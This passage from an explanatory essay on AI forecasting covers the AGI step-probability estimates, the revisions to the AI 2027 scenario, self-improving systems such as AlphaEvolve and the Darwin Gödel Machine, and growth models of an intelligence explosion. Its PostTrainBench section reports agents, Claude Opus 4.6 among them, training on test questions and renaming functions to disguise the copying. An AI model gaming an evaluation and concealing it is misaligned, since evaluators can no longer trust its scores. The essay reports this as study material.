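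Though pessimistic about some technologies, the participants were far too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, where the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 60 times too high. Across the 38 questions settled so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they were no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

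A forecaster can estimate the chance of AGI by listing the steps it requires, estimating the probability of each one given the earlier steps, and multiplying those probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used this method for an essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

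Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set strict conditions in their essay. By 2043, AI would have to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour, and companies would have to be using it at scale. An AI that surpassed every person but cost $1,000 an hour wouldn't count.

| Step | Probability given earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
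| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

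Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. Small errors in the individual probabilities compound, so a cautious forecaster who puts each of ten steps at 80% when the right figure is 90% gets a product of 11% instead of 35%.

A worse error is to ignore what the steps have in common. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 70% chance on average, and multiplying ten of those gives 2.8%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is 30%, because the steps tend to succeed together when progress is easy. A forecaster who had watched the first few steps succeed should be much more confident about the rest.

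Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they have allowed for this. They assume, for example, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also think approaching AGI would make war and regulation more likely, so conditioning lowers some of their figures. This is a reasonable use of the method, but their doubt that AI would greatly speed up hardware research is the weak point. If it did, success at the first two steps would raise the chances of the third and fifth by more than they allow.

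A chain of steps can also leave out alternative routes. For example, AI that learns more slowly than people do could still take over most work if developers trained it once and copied it millions of times. The essay answers that its steps are general enough to cover different technologies, but any route they miss would raise the total probability.

Events since 2023 bear most directly on the cost step, which has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need a rate within a factor of 10,000 of that. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 2 × 10^13 operations a second at 100 tokens a second. The brain estimate is at least five million times higher. Models like this aren't AGI, and a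 harder job may need many of them at once. But they already do programming work that takes people hours, so the brain now looks like a poor guide to how much computation a lot of mental work needs.

On the learning step, companies now train models on many attempts in parallel, though mainly for work that a program can check. This is roughly what fast learning would require, according to the essay. Chip production has also grown quickly. Progress in language models is much weaker evidence about the robot step.

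No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far, but that is weak evidence against the essay. Its last five probabilities multiply to a 38% chance of avoiding derailment over twenty years. If the risk were spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first three and a half years would be 84%.

Correcting the technical estimates doesn't make the forecast high. It rises to 10% if the first three steps are certain, and to 38% if all five technical steps are. Much of the disagreement with people who expect AGI soon is therefore about politics and how much of the economy AI must take over to count as AGI.

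### AI 2027 and its revisions

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a forecast that ran to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got most of it right. Its list of misses includes US limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the negotiation game Diplomacy, both of which happened earlier than he predicted.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates most of its research and speeds up its progress tenfold by the middle of 2027. *Episode 56* of Things I Know Nothing About lists the scenario's main milestones as a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December.

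In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), scenario co-author Lifland explains that its dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. But by publication Kokotajlo expected later dates, and Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's many figures for 2025 with what happened. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, coding would be automated 32 months after the scenario's publication instead of 21, at the end of 2027 instead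 of the start. With later data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

Time horizons were harder to grade because the published graph contained an error. METR's measurements advanced at 1.04 times the pace of the intended trajectory but only 0.66 times the pace of the published one, so an evaluator could have called the forecast accurate or much too fast.

The group also maintains a mathematical model of AI progress. Early versions predicted when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) added two other inputs. One was the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for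 every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they preferred, was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

In the simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date is November 2027. With a five-month doubling time but a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date is spring 2030. Most estimates of uplift come from surveys in which employees judge their own speed, so a modest bias in their answers could move the forecast by a year or more.

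The group has revised its forecasts in both directions.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario; Lifland's median 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think 2027 likely |

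Newspapers reported the January revision as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had moved his date earlier by April. In August the dates changed little. Progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but the prediction that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026 had failed.

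The November revision was the most abrupt. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

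To update the model, the forecasters ran it as before and kept only the runs that reached a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the matching runs is sound if the model is right and the world happens to be one of its unusual cases. But the model had given this result a probability of less than 4%, which is also a reason to doubt the model. If its structure is wrong, the remaining runs match the November figure for the wrong reasons, and their dates are of little use. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

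In August most measures were behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but in November the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of it. Whether the world is ahead of the scenario therefore depends on the measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the revision but worried that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and argued that much of the evidence had been public for months.

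### Were narrow milestones easier to predict?

The forecasts erred in both directions. Simon's was at least four decades too early, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress for most of 2025. The tournament's forecasters and the surveyed researchers underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics, and the August model underestimated acceleration.

Narrow milestones were easier to predict when they were about a year away and already had a trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a survey from the start of 2025 was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Respondents predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual top score was 81%. They were less accurate about the effects of AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they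 underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

Defining the target narrowly did little to make longer-range forecasts more accurate. Chess took 29 years longer than Simon and Newell had predicted, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved 24 years before the date researchers had given for such a problem. In both cases, the forecasters had no series of results leading up to the milestone, so they had to guess how much harder it was than what machines could already do. Forecasters have the same difficulty with AGI, and they also have trouble agreeing on what would count as AGI.

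Half of the respondents in the 2025 survey expected human-level AI by 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to that forecast, because someone can extend a benchmark trend correctly and still be wrong about what the scores mean for the rest of human work. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no connection in its tournament between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risk of human extinction by 2100.

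## Programs that have improved their own code

Yudkowsky's optimising compiler could improve its own code once, but then could find no more improvements. Since 2025, several AI systems built on language models have gone further, either by rewriting the tools they work with or by speeding up the computing that trains their successors. Their developers have published figures for the gains from each kind of change.

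### What a program can change without new chips

On a fixed set of chips, software can improve four parts of an AI system. A change to one part may or may not improve the system's ability to find further changes.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the search for further improvements | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A better tool for editing files | Immediate, if the agent that uses the scaffold also rewrites it | What the model could do with ideal tools |
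| Code that runs on the chips | Faster matrix multiplication | The same model runs faster or in more copies, but has no better ideas | The chips' peak speed |
| Training procedure | Better data or a better learning rule | None until someone trains a new model | Unknown |
| The model's weights (its parameters) | Further training on research tasks | Immediate, if the retrained model takes over the search | Unknown, but training needs tasks with reliable grades |

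The limit is easiest to calculate for code that runs on the chips. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do per second if it never had to wait for data. Code that runs at 50% of the peak can at most double in speed, however capable the program rewriting it becomes. If one rewrite brings the code to 75%, it runs 1.5 times as fast, and all later rewrites together can speed it up by at most another third.

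A better training procedure reduces the number of operations needed to train a model, so its gains aren't limited by a chip's peak speed. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. On chips already running at a tenth of their peak speed, faster code could have sped up training by a factor of ten at most.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a system for improving programs whose results a computer can score. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it repeats four steps:

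1. It puts some of the programs found so far into a prompt.
2. Two of Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code. The faster model tries many ideas, and the stronger one makes more considered suggestions.
3. An automatic evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The program and its score go into a database, which supplies material for the next prompt.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The user typically provides the evaluator, so a person still decides what counts as an improvement.

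Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing. One result was a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another was a faster kernel, a small program that does one basic calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve. It became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. (AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a future Google chip, but that gain had to wait for the chip.)

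The 23% kernel speedup cut total training time by only 1% because the kernel accounts for a small part of training. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saving equals 1% of total training time, the kernel took up only about 5% of the total, so even eliminating its running time entirely would have saved only about 5%.

A 1% saving is also small compared with ordinary progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, researchers achieve a 1% gain about every three days.

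The saving feeds back into AlphaEvolve because Google can use it to train the next Gemini a little longer. But under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, 1% more compute lowers a model's loss by only about 0.05%, which would hardly help it find the next kernel any sooner. The time saved for engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, which frees the experts for other research.

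Many one-off gains can still add up. AlphaEvolve sped up one version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, by up to 32.5%. According to a daily.dev summary of a later Google DeepMind post, it also cut the storage that software takes up by 9% and unnecessary data writes in one of Google's databases by 20%, and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its models. Klarna's code had probably been tuned less than Google's, so it had more room for improvement.

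AlphaEvolve's method is easier to reuse than the individual improvements it finds. Engineers may have to tune a kernel again for a different chip, but they can apply AlphaEvolve to any problem for which they can write an evaluator. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. An evaluator tests a kernel or a geometric construction quickly and conclusively, but a company may have to train a large model to learn whether a new training procedure produces a better one.

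### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's search method stays the same however many kernels it improves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the agent rewrites its own scaffold and then uses the new version to make the next change. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its code only after proving the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

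The experiment started with one deliberately simple coding agent, made up of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The model's weights never changed. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that had high scores and had produced few new agents. The chosen agent analysed the records of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the resulting agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

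Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They then tried the best agents with other models and on whichever test each agent had not been developed for.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
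| SWE-bench Verified, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot is a reason to be careful with the higher figure. When researchers pick the best of dozens of agents by their scores on 50 tasks, the top score is partly due to luck. Even so, the score on the full test more than doubled.

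In one control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never used their new abilities to change the code. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system did better, which is evidence that its gains compounded, unlike the compiler's, because improved agents were also better at making improvements.

In the other control, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version. It also did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. With the archive, the system could return to older agents or keep building on a promising one that had scored badly. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

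Improvement in the full system may still have been close to levelling off. The successful changes included viewing files by line, replacing a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts before selecting the best. Human-built agents already had features like these, and the system's best agent on SWE-bench scored about the same as the best open-source agent whose results the test's organisers had reproduced. Much of the rise from 20% to 50% was therefore catching up with existing agents from a simple start. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and its best agent was still behind the leading commercial ones.

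The improvements carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the original scaffold, but it scored 59.5% in the new one. The results were mixed between tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot itself, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

The design also assumes that an agent that scores better on programming tests will be better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which relies less on this assumption because it judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Agents in the original system also could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which it modifies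 itself, and that its gains extend to several kinds of task. All these systems depend on an underlying model that they do not improve.

### Agents that train other models

To improve the model itself, an agent has to be able to train one. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a test on which to raise its score, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The agent had to find the data, write the training code and submit the improved model. The benchmark used four pretrained models and seven tests, covering areas such as mathematics, science and programming.

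The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Untrained models often fail only because they answer in the wrong format. The models scored 18.1% without any training when Rank and colleagues showed them a few worked examples, so most of the agent's improvement may have come from teaching them how to present an answer.

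Agents did best on narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling (writing correct commands for other software), while Google's own version scored 67%. Google had trained its version to be good at many things, whereas the agent had only one test to prepare for. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving equally at other valuable work, and a model trained only for function calling is a small example of this.

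Extra time didn't always help. Agents brought the average to between 10% and 12% in the first hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. When given 20 hours, agents often stopped before using ten. Newer models raised scores more reliably than extra time did. Anthropic's best result rose from 9.9% to 17.1% to 23.2% across models released within about six months.

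Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. Opus 4.6 did this most often, with 12 flagged cases in 84 runs, and in one case it renamed functions, which disguised the copying. The researchers gave flagged runs the untrained model's score. A self-improving system without such a check would count cheating as progress and keep the model that had memorised the answers.

In PostTrainBench, agents train much smaller models and stay the same themselves, so the feedback loop isn't closed. Later systems have raised scores on it mainly by organising the agent's work better, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). RSI-Dojo aims to go further by building the skill into a model's weights. It produces many post-training tasks for agents to attempt, and developers can then train a model on records of their attempts.

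If a company did this with its best model, it could repeat the process without pretraining a new model each time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions repeated post-training as a way to avoid training runs that can take three months or more, but adds that nobody knows how much it can improve a model.

### Choosing which experiments to run

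Finding a better training procedure also requires judgement about what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this judgement separately from programming. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each of the eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data, had a budget of 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same AI programmer, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

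The main measure is a compute multiplier. A model that needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Among the best models of their time, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

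The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's improvement over a weak starting solution, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The two trends can differ because results often improve very slowly towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 10 hours and 100 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 95 has a multiplier of a quarter, and one that reaches 100 in the same time has a multiplier of 1. The second model's final score is about 5% higher, but its multiplier is four times as large. A forecaster should use the multiplier to estimate how much computing a better researcher saves, and the final score to estimate how much better the results become.

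Newer models also find improvements later in a run. After the first 30 hours, 21% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 improved on their chosen solution, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. More than half of Fable's runs gained nothing in the last quarter of the budget. Fable was also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, but Fable rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

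Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, since progress could slow once models have tried the known methods. They had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions. Some used standard recipes and others combined or modified published methods. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method, so the result doesn't show that the models lack an ability that the experts have.

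The tasks were easier than company research in one important way, because the model could get a quick and reliable score for each solution. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by about half, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The newer model kept most of its advantage over the older one, so the trend over time might be similar on problems that are harder to score.

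Models seem weaker at judging which projects are worth doing, a skill TasteVal does not measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves.

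Full research projects combine all these skills. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Such a system creates a feedback loop only if its findings improve its next version. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that early evidence from a test called InnovationEval suggests AI cannot yet automate AI research.

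Forecasts depend heavily on how far the TasteVal trend carries over to research inside AI companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the chance that better experiment choice alone could sustain an acceleration, once AI had automated coding, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing experiments grows as fast in company research as on their single-chip tasks. Companies run many experiments at once on far more chips, and Jaffe and Sherburn expect the skill of using chips in parallel to grow even faster. But if models improve more slowly at choosing which problems to work on, the forecast dates are too early.

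## The growth equation for AI that does AI research

To turn a measured skill into a date for superintelligence, Jaffe and Sherburn needed a model of how research produces progress. Most models of this kind rest on an equation that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In it, the speed of progress depends on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered. For AI, it is

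d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the research effort that goes into improving it.

Researchers usually measure software quality by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as reaching a given capability takes less training compute. They can measure research effort by the number of researchers, or by some combination of researchers and the compute they use.

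The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers find improvements only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ. With a fixed staff, each doubling of software quality halves this rate if β is 1 and cuts it by 29% if β is 0.5.

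### What changes when AI does all the research

As long as people do the research, progress slows unless their number grows. Chip makers, plant breeders and drug companies have all needed many more researchers to keep improving their products at the same rate. To hold the growth rate constant, *E*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so the necessary growth in effort depends on the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is 2, each doubling of effort doubles software quality twice, but if *r* is one half, researchers have to quadruple their effort to double software quality.

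AI researchers would multiply as the software improved, even on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues describe two ways in which this could happen. If an improvement halves the cost of running a model, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If it makes the model more capable instead, the number of AI researchers stays the same but each one does better work. Chan and colleagues assume that twice the training efficiency is then worth twice as many researchers, though they call this assumption "potentially questionable". In both cases effort is proportional to software quality, so *A* can replace *E* in the equation:

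d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Here *c* is a constant. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because improvements are harder to find. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

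Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. The report expresses the premise missing from Good's 1965 argument as a number, *r*, that researchers can try to measure. Even with full automation of AI research, an intelligence explosion happens only if *r* exceeds 1.

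### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 article for Epoch AI, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field every year, and measured progress using earlier estimates of how fast each field's algorithms had become more efficient.

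The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The last two intervals include values both below and above 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with either accelerating or slowing progress.

The intervals are wide partly because the data contain little information. The equation has three unknowns (λ, β and a constant for the general productivity of research). *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that a researcher needs to know the software's quality on at least four dates to calculate all three. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field. They therefore started from a broad range of plausible values and used the data to narrow it, so their results also depend on the range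 they started from.

A quicker way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, *r* is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If effort also triples, *r* is 1. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time, but otherwise it can mislead. For example, if a field stopped hiring, its software would still improve for years, and dividing by an effort growth rate of zero would make *r* infinite.

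Erdil and colleagues had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Frequent updates let them track its efficiency from 2013 to 2024, including a jump in 2020 when it began to use neural networks. They estimated *r* for computer chess at 0.825, which is below the threshold. A single game is weak evidence about AI research in general, but this result is a reason to be careful with the higher estimates from fields with worse data.

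Effort is also hard to measure in chess. Erdil and colleagues point out that a researcher could count only the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrower group often grows much faster, which gives a lower *r*. The data are rarely enough to choose between such measures. In many fields, no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Nobody believes this, so the result mainly shows how little we can learn about λ from the data.

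Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort without counting papers. They estimated that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's computing grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by a factor of about 2.3. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because it made up about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. On these figures, research effort grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year. They assumed algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 3 a year, which makes *r* about 0.96.

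Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores that algorithms have been improving sixfold a year, which would make *r* 1.56 instead. Uncertainty about how fast algorithms have been improving is therefore enough by itself to move *r* across the threshold.

### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are right. Those estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40−1.01), or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

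For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, which is roughly how long algorithms have recently taken to become twice as efficient. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software quality has risen 512-fold, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If λ is instead 0.73 and β stays at 1.01, *r* is about 0.72, close to the bottom of one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals. Each doubling then takes 1.21 times as long as the one before, and nine doublings take more than eight years.

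| Doubling | λ = 1.40: months it takes | Total months | λ = 0.73: months it takes | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 34.4 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 14.4 | 60.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 21.3 | 99.5 |

At a constant pace, nine doublings would take 40.5 months. (The left-hand case would reach infinite quality soon after the ninth doubling, so the equation must fail at some point before that.)

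The length of the first doubling also affects the timetable, but not whether progress accelerates. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year rather than 6, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and the 17 months become 29.

Knowing *r* is not enough to calculate a timetable, because *r* is the ratio of λ to β, and the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an *r* of 1.25 and a λ of 0.4, which gives a β of 0.32. The growth rate then rises by only 6% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would take more than six years to become ten times as fast. By then the software would have doubled about 41 times, making it trillions of times better, and it might reach a physical limit long before that. With the same *r* but a β of 1.01, the tenfold acceleration would take about two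 years.

Researchers have estimated the ratio of λ to β better than either exponent alone. *GATE* takes the ratio from Erdil and colleagues, divides its chosen λ by that ratio to get β, and allows for roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in β. Ho and Whitfill consider their own values of λ unrealistic. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but studies of other kinds of research usually find that it makes progress less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill hope that the errors in λ and β cancel out in the ratio. Even if the errors do cancel there, the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β, so it is much less reliable than the claim that *r* exceeds 1.

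### A test that doesn't assume full automation

So far AI has automated only part of AI research, so research effort doesn't yet rise in proportion to software quality. Cunningham and colleagues offer a test that works at any stage of automation. They follow the feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and that effort improves the algorithms further.

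The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs if

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the same quantity as *r*. Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that 1% better software produces 1% more research effort, so the other two numbers multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to *r* being greater than 1. If AI can help with only some of the work, effort responds less to capability, and *r* has to be higher to meet the condition.

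Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the test with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimated from Epoch AI's data that a 1% increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. Raising the score by one point therefore requires algorithms about 15% more efficient.

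With a return to research of 1, improving algorithms by 15% takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore drive an acceleration only if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

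To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

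The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the staff overestimated their own gains, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be a gain of about 4% per point. Making people four times as productive also doesn't make research four times as productive, since research depends on computing as well as labour.

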